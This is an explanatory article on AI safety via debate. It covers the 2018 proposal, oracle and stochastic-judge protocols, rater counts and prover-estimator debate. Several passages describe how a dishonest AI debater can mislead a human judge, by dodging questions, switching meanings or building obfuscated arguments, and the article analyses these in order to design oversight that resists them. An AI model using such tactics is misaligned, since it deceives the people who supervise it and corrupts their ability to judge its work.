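# Probabilistic models of the human judge in AI debate

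## Debate protocols and what they assume about the judge

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a person judges which argued better, and the verdict is used as the reward to train both systems. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and computer scientists have since built several versions with mathematical guarantees. These guarantees require a mathematical description of the judge. The earliest descriptions assume the judge has one fixed answer to each question. Later ones let the answer vary or bring probabilities into the debate in some other way.

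### The 2018 proposal

Both debaters see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making brief statements up to a limit. The judge then picks a winner, and the game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues use the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Debater A says Alaska and debater B says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards B, until A objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. B answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never has to compare every destination, or even list everything relevant to these two, because the debaters, who both want to win, have picked out the line of argument that matters. The judge only has to decide who is ahead when that argument ends.

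In the board game Go, a novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good, but can count the score once two strong programs have played the game out. The hope that debate can similarly help a judge evaluate arguments in general rests on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that claim fails for some judge or some kind of question, training will reward persuasive falsehoods there.

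To see how far a weak judge could reach in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with an algorithm H, which takes a statement and returns 1 for true or 0 for false. H must run in polynomial time: its running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, H can answer the questions in the complexity class P. If a debater may hand it a piece of evidence x, the debater wins whenever some x gives H(q, x) = 1, and the reach grows to the class NP. Add an opponent's reply y, and A wins if

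∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if A has a statement that survives every possible reply. When the number of turns may grow with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. The argument gives the debaters unlimited computing power and gives the judge perfect reliability. Irving and colleagues call the judges in their theory "limited but free of error".

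The one experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used an image classifier as the judge, which had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Free-form argument did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated human judges who spent about an hour on it, because the dishonest debater dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak spots. Newer results are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used debates about 10 scientific and technological discoveries. Its main finding is the one in the title,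 but the models differed. In one condition, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as judge from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop just short of statistical significance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to model judges, on the narrower task of labelling a stronger model's answers for training.

### The judge as an oracle

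Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, replaced the algorithm H with an oracle. In complexity theory, an oracle answers any question in a single step, and its inner workings are hidden. Here it stands for human judgment and gives yes-or-no answers. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, observe that all earlier theory of debate treats human judgment as a black box of this kind.

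The verifier, rather than the person, now decides the debate as a whole. It is a procedure that reads the debate, queries the oracle where needed, and outputs 1 if A wins or 0 if B wins. The debaters may also query the oracle, but in practice this means the model predicts, from what it learned in training, how a person would answer. Only the verifier's queries take human time, because they are put to a human rater.

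A working protocol guarantees completeness and soundness. Completeness means that if A's claim is true and A plays honestly, the verifier outputs 1 (a win for A) with probability at least c, whatever B does. Soundness means that if the claim is false and B plays honestly, the verifier outputs 1 with probability at most s, whatever A does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require c to be above one half and s below it, so that repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap. With an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question, they reach c = 1 and s = 0.

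The simplest protocol that does so has three steps. One use Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind is checking contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. For example, the claim might be that at least 85 of the 100 clauses in a lease bind the tenant.

1. A writes out every step: a yes or no beside each clause, as a human would answer, and a running count down to the total.
2. B points to one line.
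3. The verifier checks that line alone, given the earlier entries it depends on. If the line is a sum, the verifier does the sum. If it is a yes or no about a clause, the verifier puts that clause to a human. A wins if the line is right, and B wins if it is wrong.

The proof is short. If the claim is true, A can write the correct list, so any line B picks will be correct. If the claim is false, at least one line must be wrong, because if every line followed correctly from the earlier ones, the list would end in the correct total. B can work through the same lease, find the bad line and win. For a task of T steps, each honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, and the verifier asks a human at most one question, however large T is.

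The drawback is that A must write the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* acknowledges that, for some tasks, an AI system's own reasoning might be short while the version a person could follow is too long for any system to produce.

### Questioning a copy of a debater

Later protocols also rely on cross-examination, which came out of the OpenAI physics debates. In one problem, an iceberg with an air bubble inside floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, "its displacement" increases, and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and air together, an increase would cause a spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater switched meanings depending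 on which half of the argument the honest debater attacked, and the honest debater had too little space to explain the trick to the judge.

Barnes and colleagues therefore let a debater question a copy of the opponent taken right after it made the statement, so the copy has no information about the attack that followed. If the copy sticks to one meaning, the questioner attacks whichever half that meaning makes false. If its answers vary, the questioner can show the judge the contradiction. The rules allow about ten attempts at a question, and the questioner chooses which answer to show. The judge is instructed to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so a debater proven to have lied loses.

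Human debaters cannot be copied, so Barnes and colleagues had to devise substitutes such as teams of two. Copying a language model is easy because one can run the same model again with the later messages removed. In the formal version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the verifier read only selected parts of the transcript, so it can skip 99 clauses of the lease.

### When one question gets several answers

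The three-step protocol is no longer sound once people disagree. Suppose 50 of the lease's clauses plainly bind the tenant and 10 plainly do not. The other 40 divide opinion, and a randomly chosen rater says yes to each of them 62% of the time. If a fresh rater judged each clause, the count would average about 75 and would reach 85 in fewer than one run in a thousand. Yet A can write yes beside all 40 divided clauses and announce a total of 90. B can do no better than challenge one of them, and the verifier's single rater will back A 62% of the time.

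An honest A can also lose, because whichever answer it writes beside a divided clause, B can challenge it and win at least 38% of the time. Irving and colleagues had noticed a similar problem in debates about simulations with random steps, where a dishonest debater can choose every random outcome so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. The 2023 random-answer protocol fixes the problem by having A write a probability instead of the yes or no used in the simple protocol.

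The probability could mean several different things. One of the divided clauses obliges the tenant to repaint before moving out, but it is on a page the tenant never initialled. When 100 raters are asked whether the clause binds the tenant, 62 say yes. One of those 62, asked again on 20 widely spaced days, says yes on 19 of them, or 95%. The same person, asked how likely it is that the clause binds the tenant, says 70%.

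These invented numbers are consistent because they measure different things. The 62% is the share of raters in a pool who answer yes, and the 95% is how often one person answers yes when asked repeatedly. The 70% is how likely a person says the claim is to be true. Someone who thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true will say yes nearly every time if they have to choose between yes and no. If all 100 raters think it is 55% likely, all 100 might say yes. A 62% share can also come from 62 raters who would always say yes and 38 who would always say no.

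To model a judge whose answers vary, theorists use a stochastic oracle, which gives an independent random yes-or-no answer each time it is queried. A verifier that picks a new rater from a large pool for every query approximates this, even if each rater is perfectly consistent. Asking one person repeatedly does not, because people remember their earlier answers. A judge who states a probability doesn't fit the model either, because the oracle answers only yes or no.

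### Noise, systematic error and calibration

Noise is random variation in answers to the same question, and averaging more answers reduces it. The standard error on the 62% is about five percentage points with 100 raters and half a point with 10,000. Systematic error shifts answers in one direction, and more answers do not remove it. If a court would throw out the repainting clause, the majority is wrong, and adding raters only gives a more precise estimate of its size. Irving and colleagues suggested majority votes among several judges as one remedy for belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Voting helps only to the extent that the judges do not share the belief.

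A stochastic oracle models noise in human judgment but not systematic error. On their conference slides, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras list noisy human judgment among the challenges their model meets, and put questions that judges "systematically get wrong" under future work. The model omits systematic error because of how it defines truth. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal analyses of debate treat human answers as the definition of what is correct, so inside the model the raters cannot all be mistaken about the repainting clause. Zhang and colleagues instead treat the human as a verifier who can make mistakes when checking, so they need a separate bound on how often that happens.

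Calibration is a property of stated probabilities. A person is calibrated if about 70% of the claims they give a 70% probability turn out to be true, and likewise at every other level. Measuring calibration takes many claims whose truth is later established, so one clause is not enough. A judge can also be calibrated without being useful. If half the claims in a set are true, a person who answers 50% to all of them is perfectly calibrated, but their answers don't help anyone tell the true claims from the false ones. Answer frequencies need not be calibrated either. If 62% of raters say the clause binds, it does not follow that 62% of clauses with the same split turn out to bind.

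### Who supplies the probability

In the formal protocols, the human never gives a probability. The three-step protocol contains no probabilities. In the random-answer protocol, debater A predicts how often people will say yes, and the raters say only yes or no. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which debater B assigns probabilities to A's subclaims, and the human oracle answers yes or no only in the last round. Li and colleagues return to a judge with fixed answers. The probabilities in their protocol are the chances that B picks each subclaim for checking, not anyone's belief about whether the subclaim is true.

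In the experiments in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges gave probabilities so that they could express low confidence when a debate was confusing or had taught them little. The researchers reasoned that debate can still be useful for oversight when it fails to settle a question, provided the judges are calibrated well enough that a debater can't exploit their confidence when they are wrong.

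## A debate protocol for a judge who answers at random

If a fresh rater judges each of the lease's 100 clauses, the number of yeses will vary from one run to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore define a claim as true if a plan of this kind would end in yes in more than two thirds of runs, and false if it would do so in fewer than one third. Their guarantee does not cover plans in between. The claim that at least 85 clauses bind the tenant is false by this definition, because the count almost never reaches 85.

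Developers already treat human judgments as random draws in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where they train a language model on people's preferences between its answers.

### The rules

The debate goes through the plan one step at a time. At each step:

1. A states a probability p̂ that the next answer is yes, given the answers so far. For the repainting clause, an honest A says 62%.
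2. The debaters draw a random number together. A asks a copy of B for a number between 0 and 1, B asks a copy of A for another, and they add the two and drop any whole part. If the copies give 0.81 and 0.45, the sum is 1.26 and the result is 0.26.
3. A records a yes if the result is no higher than p̂, and a no otherwise. Since 0.26 is below 0.62, the repainting clause counts as binding in this run.
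4. B either accepts the step or stops the debate.

If B never stops the debate, the last recorded answer decides it. If B does stop it, the verifier puts the disputed question to r raters and works out the share who say yes. B wins if that share differs from p̂ by 1/(4d) or more, and A wins otherwise. The constants are

d = ⌈150K⌉ and r = 192 d² ln 100,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and K measures how strongly the plan's outcome reacts to small changes in the raters' answers. With K = 1, d is 150 and A's figure has to be within 1/600 of the raters' share, or a sixth of a percentage point.

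The joint draw is fair as long as one debater is honest. If one of the two numbers is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the other is chosen without knowledge of it, the result is also uniformly distributed. The debaters therefore question copies, which have not seen the opponent's number.

These rules prevent the trick that worked in the lease debate, where A wrote yes beside all 40 divided clauses. If A states 62% for each of them, the draws produce about 25 yeses and the total stays near 75. If A states 100%, B stops the debate and wins, because only about 62% of the raters say yes.

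B sees the draw before deciding whether to stop the debate, so a dishonest B could stop it when it dislikes the result. This doesn't help B, because the raters test the percentage A stated, not the draw. An honest A passes that test at least 98% of the time.

### The caffeine example

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes a plan in plain language to search the literature, leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomized controlled trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks. The remaining steps are to pool the results with a random-effects model and then use meta-regression to look for the sources of differences between studies.

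Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgment, so that step is a question for the oracle. Suppose A leaves a study out and says that 3/4 of raters would find a clear flaw in it. B thinks this is wrong and stops the debate. The question goes to human raters, and A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4. With K = 1, the share must be between 74.83% and 75.17%.

The dispute is about how people would answer, so nobody has to establish whether the study really is flawed. With A's figure of 3/4, the joint draw leaves the study out of three runs in four on average and includes it otherwise. The figure therefore doesn't settle whether the study belongs in the analysis, and the plan's chance of ending in yes is an average over many possible sets of studies.

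In an extension of the protocol, A, rather than the researcher, writes the plan and justifies each step. The debate then covers both checking the justifications and carrying out the plan, and the winning probabilities are the same as before.

### How sensitive a plan is to its answers

A plan M is K-Lipschitz at an oracle O if, for every other oracle O′ and every input x,

|P[M with O says yes to x] − P[M with O′ says yes to x]| < K · s,

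where s is the largest difference between the two oracles' probabilities of yes on any one question. If no answer frequency moves by more than one percentage point, the plan's chance of ending in yes moves by less than K points.

Consider a plan that asks one question and passes the answer straight through. Its chance of yes is the answer frequency itself, so K = 1. (Strictly, K has to be slightly above 1, because the definition uses "less than".)

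A plan with 100 steps that must all hold is much more sensitive. If every rater says yes at every step, the plan always ends in yes. If 99% say yes at each step, the probability of ending in yes falls to 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, so a change of one percentage point in the answers lowers it by 63 points. A change of a tenth of a point lowers it by 9.5 points, 95 times the size of the change. The ratio approaches 100 as the change shrinks, so this plan has K = 100.

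If two thirds of a very large number of raters support a yes, the majority is almost certain to say yes. If support falls to just under one half, the majority is almost certain to say no. A change of about 1/6 in support has changed the probability of a yes majority by almost 1, so K is near 6. K is lower with fewer raters (about 4 with 101) and higher for closer votes. With 51% support, K approaches 100 as the number of raters grows.

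The lease falls between these cases. The chance of the count reaching 85 passes 90% only when every clause that could gain support gains about 26 points. That is a large change in opinion, and it gives a K of roughly 3.5.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a plan with a very large K may not be worth running. They compare two statistics about a population's answers to a yes-or-no question. A few wrong answers hardly change the average, but a single one changes whether the number of yeses is odd or even. Every estimate of how people answer contains small errors, so they consider the odd-or-even question almost meaningless.

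The argument is less convincing for the 100-step chain, because people often want to know whether every step of a long argument holds. The three-step protocol from the previous section can check the chain with a single human answer if all raters agree on every step, but problems arise when support for each step is only 99%.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 6.2 of the paper covers any question that a K-Lipschitz plan with T steps can decide. An honest A wins with a true claim with probability at least 3/5 (completeness), and A wins with a false claim against an honest B with probability at most 2/5 (soundness). Repeating the debate widens the gap. The verifier needs O(K²) answers from raters, or at most a constant times K², and an honest debater's computing time grows in proportion to K² T log T.

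An honest A with a true claim doesn't know the exact answer frequencies, so it estimates each one from 192 d² ln(100T) simulated answers. Each estimate is within 1/(8d) of the true frequency except with probability 1/(50T), so the chance that any estimate falls outside this range during the debate is at most 1/50. If B stops the debate, the raters' share will also be within 1/(8d) of the true frequency at least 98% of the time. When both errors are smaller than 1/(8d), A's estimate and the raters' share differ by less than 1/(4d), so A wins the dispute.

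If B lets the debate run to the end, A's small errors remain in it. The joint draw gives a yes with exactly the probability A stated, so the recorded answers look just like a run of the plan with a slightly different pool of raters, for whom A's figures are exactly right. The altered oracle differs from the real one by less than 1/d on every question. Because the plan is K-Lipschitz, its chance of ending in yes has changed by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150. A therefore wins with probability at least

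(2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)² ≈ 0.63.

One factor of 49/50 allows for a bad estimate by A, and the other allows for an unlucky sample of raters.

Now suppose A's claim is false and B is honest. B makes its own estimates and stops the debate when A's figure is at least 1/(2d) away from them. That is twice the margin the verifier uses, so B objects only when it is very likely to win. A can get away with errors of up to about 3/(4d) at every step, and can choose their direction to suit its case. The altered oracle is still within 1/d of the real one, so A's chance of winning is at most

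1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5.

The 1/3 is the highest probability that the plan accepts a false claim. A's tolerated errors add at most 1/150, and the last two terms allow for random error in B's estimates and in the verifier's sample.

### The computer-checked version

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the proof in Lean 4, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called it "a fairly simple theorem" and a useful exercise in learning the language.

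The Lean theorem gives the honest debater a success probability of 3/5 on either side, which is equivalent to the printed result of completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. The constants inside the protocol differ between the two versions, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the ones in Lean. The 150 and 192 above and the rater counts below are for the printed protocol.

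The Lean version also takes its random numbers from outside the debate, so the debaters don't have to produce them. It counts only oracle queries, not memory use. According to the *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the summary published with the code, K has to hold only for the input being debated, which makes the theorem slightly stronger.

The Lean code also avoids a gap in the printed proof, which replaces A's figures with a single altered oracle. That replacement works only if no question is asked twice. For example, a plan might ask raters the same question in two very large batches and end in yes if the results differ noticeably. With any fixed oracle the batches will almost certainly match, so K is small. But A could create a difference by stating a figure slightly too high throughout the first batch and slightly too low throughout the second, staying within B's tolerance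 each time. In the code that Irving posted, each step receives the full list of earlier answers. Because the list grows at every step, no two steps involve the same question. K then has to allow for a separate change at each step.

The test as printed also allows small errors in steps that involve no human judgment, such as adding up the clauses. K does not cover these errors, which could accumulate over a long calculation. A simple fix is to require exactly 0% or 100% for such steps.

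### How many raters a dispute takes

The formula for r gives the following numbers for the four plans.

| Plan | K | Margin allowed, in percentage points | Answers for one dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, passed straight through | 1 | 0.17 | 20 million |
| The lease: at least 85 of 100 clauses | about 3.5 | 0.05 | 244 million |
| Very large vote with two-thirds support | near 6 | 0.03 | 716 million |
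| 100 steps that must all hold | 100 | 0.002 | 199 billion |

The last figure is about 24 times the number of people alive. A debate needs that many raters at most once, because it ends when B objects, and a debate without an objection needs none. Raters take part only during training. Afterwards, the debaters still run the protocol, and A's answer stands unless B objects.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose these constants to make the proof simple, and much smaller ones would do. If 10 replaces 150 in the formula for d, the same proof still gives a completeness of 0.54 and a soundness of 0.49. With K = 1, the number of answers drops from 20 million to about 88,000. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error that is tighter than the one in the paper, cuts this by another factor of six, to about 15,000. However, replacing 150 with 10 shrinks the gap between completeness and soundness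 from 20 points to 5, so it takes more debates to tell a true claim from a false one.

Better constants do not change how the cost grows with K. A pollster who wants to estimate a share of around 75% to within one point, with 95% confidence, needs

1.96² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 7,200 people.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many raters. An error of one point at every step can move the debate's outcome by up to K points, so the margin has to shrink by a factor of K and the sample has to grow by a factor of K². If a margin of one point were good enough for K = 1, then K = 6 would require about 259,000 raters and K = 100 would require 72 million. The same K² growth applies to any verifier that checks A's figure by counting answers from a large population.

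### When the protocol saves human effort

Without a debate, one can carry out the plan directly and put every question to a person, which takes at most T answers for a plan with T steps. A disputed debate takes a number of answers proportional to K². If K is around √T, then K² is around T and the debate saves nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that the protocol saves answers only when K grows more slowly than √T, and that the most interesting case is when K stays constant however long the plan is.

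Not every plan meets this condition. K can be as large as T itself, as in the chain of 100 steps, and then a dispute takes far more questions to people than asking about every step would. If a vote among n people has only a two-thirds chance of ending in yes, its K is about 0.8√n, which is right at the limit. A large vote with a comfortable margin is well within the limit, because its K stays near 6 whether there are a million voters or a billion.

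The constants also matter, because with the printed ones a disputed debate requires fewer human answers than carrying out the plan only if the plan asks people more than 20 million × K² questions. The lease has a K of 3.5, well below √100 = 10, but the verifier would collect 244 million answers to settle a dispute about a plan that takes only 100 answers to carry out.

### The February 2026 result on query counts

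In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how many bits a verifier must read to decide a debate correctly. They show that for any problem debate can efficiently decide, this number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They put it at around 20 for an input of a million bits.

Their method applies the idea of the three-step protocol to a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. The verifier reads which gate the second debater has challenged, then reads that gate's claimed value and its two inputs. For a circuit with m gates, the verifier reads at most log₂ m + 3 bits, nearly all of them to locate the gate.

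The figure of 20 bits is closer to a minimum than to a typical number. The paper proves that a verifier must read at least log₂ n bits whenever the answer depends on all n bits of the input, which is about 20 for a million-bit input. With the method above, the verifier reads up to 43 bits if the circuit has a trillion gates.

These 20 bits can't be compared with the 20 million answers, because the judge in the 2026 paper is a fixed procedure whose answers never vary. The debaters have unlimited computing power, and the count covers bits of the input and the transcript. The paper also considers random verifiers, but they randomly choose which bits to read, and this barely lowers the minimum number of bits. The paper leaves open how many queries a protocol would need if it also had to consult human judgment as an oracle. A short pointer to the disputed step helps a verifier find the right question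 quickly, but if raters disagree about that question, someone still has to ask enough of them.

### What the protocol assumes about raters and debaters

The calculation of r treats every answer as an independent draw, but real pools of raters are limited. A company with 5,000 raters would have to ask each of them the same question about 4,000 times to collect 20 million answers, and those answers would not be independent. If each rater has a settled opinion and those 5,000 people are the whole population of interest, asking everyone once gives the exact share. This takes far fewer answers than the formula requires, but the verdict then depends on who those 5,000 people are.

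Raters may also influence one another, or all react to the same piece of news. If this gives the answers of any two raters a correlation of just 0.01, the poll of 7,200 people has a margin of error of about 8.5 points instead of one, and adding more people barely reduces it.

The answer frequency also has to stay the same between A's prediction and the raters' answers. With K = 1, a drift of a fifth of a point can turn an accurate prediction into a losing one, and public opinion or the make-up of the rater pool could easily shift by that much during a long training run. The wording of the question can also change the frequency. In the caffeine example, A quotes passages from each study to justify its decisions. If raters see only those passages, A can influence the frequency it is supposed to predict. Different wordings count as different questions to the oracle, so the plan has to fix in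 advance what raters will read.

The honest debater needs to predict these frequencies very precisely. In the proof, an honest A's estimates are within about 0.08 percentage points of the truth when K = 1. Suppose A expects 76% of raters to see a flaw and the true figure is 75%. If B objects, A will almost certainly lose, even if it is honest and its overall claim is correct. If B makes the same mistake as A, it has no reason to object, and no rater sees the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overestimate AI systems' ability to make such predictions, and ask whether the protocol could work with debaters who predict people only approximately.

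They also suggest separating two reasons for a split among raters. A question may have no settled answer, or it may have one that many raters don't know. A figure of 62% could reflect either, and the protocol treats both the same way.

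## Prover-estimator debate: one debater assigns probabilities

In the two protocols described so far, debater A writes out its entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. In a recursive debate, A instead gives a short argument of a few large claims, B picks one of them, and A splits that claim into smaller ones. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly. If every claim splits into ten and the debate goes six levels deep, the full argument ends in a million small claims, but the debaters write out only the 60 claims along one path.

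Prover-estimator debate is a recursive protocol in which B states how likely each claim is to be true, and A, rather than B, now picks the claim to examine. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in June 2025 and corrected an error in it in July 2026. The rules and theorems below come from the corrected version.

### Obfuscated arguments

Ordinary recursive debate relies on B to pick out a false claim whenever there is one. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that B often can't, because a dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument, a false argument that both debaters know is flawed, though neither can feasibly locate the flaw.

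For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, is prime. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and RSA encryption depends on such factors being too hard to find. The dishonest debater divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. The honest debater knows this from the fast test but can't reliably tell which one, because then it could factor the number. It can only guess, and after each guess the dishonest debater splits the chosen range again.

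An honest argument can look much like a dishonest one to the judge. The honest debater might prove that the fast test is reliable, using a long series of lemmas that all have to hold. The dishonest debater can reply that one of the lemmas is wrong but that it doesn't know which. If the judge checks a few steps at random, it will probably find no errors in either argument, because almost every step of the dishonest one is also correct.

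Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would defeat a debate. The honest debater could explain that lemmas are much easier to check than ranges, so failing to find a bad lemma is stronger evidence than failing to find a bad range. They had more trouble with their physics debates, where, as far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying. The honest arguments were also long and fragile. One honest argument already had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The largest disagreement over any of its final claims was between roughly 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the dishonest arguments.

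They also give a method that works for any false claim F in formal logic. The dishonest debater picks a statement S that seems about 50% likely to be true, and argues for both "S" and "if S, then F". If S is true, the second claim is false, and if S is false, the first one is. The debater can then split each claim in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one of them is false. Finding it requires settling a series of questions that nobody in the debate can answer.

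The same thing happens in less artificial settings. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function probably has many bugs, but a reviewer can't say where they are, and the programmer may not know either.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explored one remedy, in which B challenges A to solve related problems where B has secretly planted a solution. If A fails, it probably can't solve that kind of problem, and its claims about the original ones deserve little trust. This works for only some kinds of problem. Prover-estimator debate instead lets B assign probabilities to A's claims when it doesn't know which one is wrong.

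### The rules

Debater A is the prover and debater B is the estimator. Everyone agrees in advance on a rule for combining answers, for example that a claim is true if all its subclaims are true, or if most of them are. The prover starts by answering the question yes or no, and the estimator states a probability that the correct answer is yes. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high or too low.
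2. The prover splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a joint distribution over their answers, meaning a probability for each of the 2^q possible patterns of yes and no.
4. A trusted source of randomness draws one pattern from this distribution, and the agreed rule turns it into a yes or no for the current claim. The prover gains or loses according to how this result compares with the estimator's earlier probability.
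5. The prover picks one subclaim to be the current claim in the next round, and the estimator's probability for it carries over.

After d rounds, a human judge answers the last claim yes or no, and this is the only human answer the debate uses. If the judge needs evidence from the prover, such as a passage from a document, a copy of the prover that has seen none of the debate supplies it. This prevents the prover from tailoring the evidence to the path the debate took.

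The estimator's probabilities express its uncertainty about fixed answers that it can't work out. For example, a range of numbers either contains a factor of RSA-2048 or doesn't. The human oracle in this protocol also gives one fixed answer to every question. In the lease example, by contrast, the 62% was A's prediction of the share of raters who would say yes.

The estimator has to give a joint distribution because separate probabilities can't express "exactly one of these is false". Suppose it gives each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing a factor, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is then 0.9^10, or about 35%, which contradicts the estimator's knowledge that RSA-2048 isn't prime. A joint distribution can give each range a marginal probability of 10%, meaning its probability regardless of what the others contain, and still put the chance of no factor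 at zero. Barnes and Christiano encountered the same problem in 2020 and asked debaters to state each probability conditional on the answers to earlier questions.

### Rewards that grow towards the end

The rounds count down from d to 1, and the human answer is round 0. In round k the prover receives

± r^k × (result − p), with r = 1/ρ.

Here p is the estimator's probability for the current claim, and the result is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The sign is plus if the prover said "too low" and minus if it said "too high". The parameter ρ > 1 measures how sensitive a conclusion is to errors in its subclaims. The prover also receives an opening reward of r^(d+1) if its answer to the main question matches a yes or no drawn from the estimator's opening probability. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

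With ρ = 4 and two rounds, the weights are:

| Stage | Weight | What is compared |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1/64 | The estimator's opening probability and the prover's answer |
| First split | 1/16 | The opening probability and the probabilities for the first subclaims |
| Second split | 1/4 | The probability for the chosen subclaim and those for its own subclaims |
| Human answer | 1 | The probability for the last claim and the judge's yes or no |

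Until the last stage, the protocol only tests whether the estimator's statements agree with one another. A dishonest estimator can therefore start with a large error and split it into smaller and smaller errors as the debate proceeds. The weights increase along the way, so that a small error at the end is penalized as much as a large one near the start.

### Stability and the main theorem

ρ-stability limits how much errors can shrink from a claim to its subclaims. Suppose the answers to the subclaims of one split are drawn from a joint distribution in which each answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The split is ρ-stable if, for every such distribution and every ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

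The least stable arguments are the ones where every subclaim has to hold. If an argument has ten subclaims and all are true, an estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. The estimator is then off by only 10 percentage points on each subclaim but by 100 points on the conclusion, so ρ is 10. ρ can't be higher than the number of subclaims, because the conclusion is wrong only if the answer to at least one subclaim is wrong. Many arguments have a much lower ρ.

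Theorem 6.1 of the paper concerns the prover's average payoff rather than its chance of winning. Its completeness half assumes that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim in its argument on all but a fraction γ of the questions, and that the argument is ρ-stable at every split on all but a fraction γ. An honest prover then has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of the questions, whatever the estimator does and however much computing power it has.

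The soundness half covers every possible prover. For each one there is an estimator that holds its average payoff to at most

c/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where c is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a margin that can be as small as one likes, at a price. The price is the size of the estimator, which is at most proportional to

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question. The estimator may also consult the prover's strategy at every step of its own calculation.

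If γ is zero, a prover that always answers correctly can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), while one that is right on 80% of questions earns at most 0.8 times that amount plus η. Soundness doesn't require stability, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by making its argument fragile.

### Why it doesn't pay the estimator to lie

Suppose that in the two-round debate from the table, the correct answer is yes, the prover says so, and the estimator opens with 50% instead of 100%. This saves the estimator half the opening reward, or 1/128.

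The estimator now has to justify its 50%. Because the argument is stable with ρ = 4, the estimator must be off by at least 1/8 on some subclaim to move the conclusion by 1/2. The prover picks the subclaim with the largest error. At the next split, the estimator must be off by at least 1/32 on a smaller subclaim, and the prover picks that one. The human then gives the correct answer, and the estimator loses 1/32, four times what it saved at the start.

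Giving correct probabilities earlier would not have helped the estimator. If it gives them at the first split, they are inconsistent with its opening 50%, and it loses 1/16 × 1/2 = 1/32. If it gives them at the second split, it loses 1/4 × 1/8, which is also 1/32.

The general proof adds up what the estimator can gain at each stage compared with being honest. Let e_(d+1) be its opening error and e_k its largest error on the subclaims in round k. Stability limits the error in the result to ρe_k, and the prover has always picked the worst subclaim from the round before, so in round k the estimator gains at most

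r^k (ρ e_k − e_(k+1)) = r^(k−1) e_k − r^k e_(k+1).

The two sides are equal because r = 1/ρ. When these gains are added up from round d down to round 1, each middle term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves e_1 − r^d e_(d+1). The human answer then costs the estimator e_1, and the opening error saved it r^(d+1) e_(d+1). The total is

−(r^d − r^(d+1)) e_(d+1),

a loss whenever the opening probability was wrong. The published proof gives the bottom term as e_0, which appears to be a slip. The sum produces the stated result only if the loss there is e_1, the error carried down from round 1.

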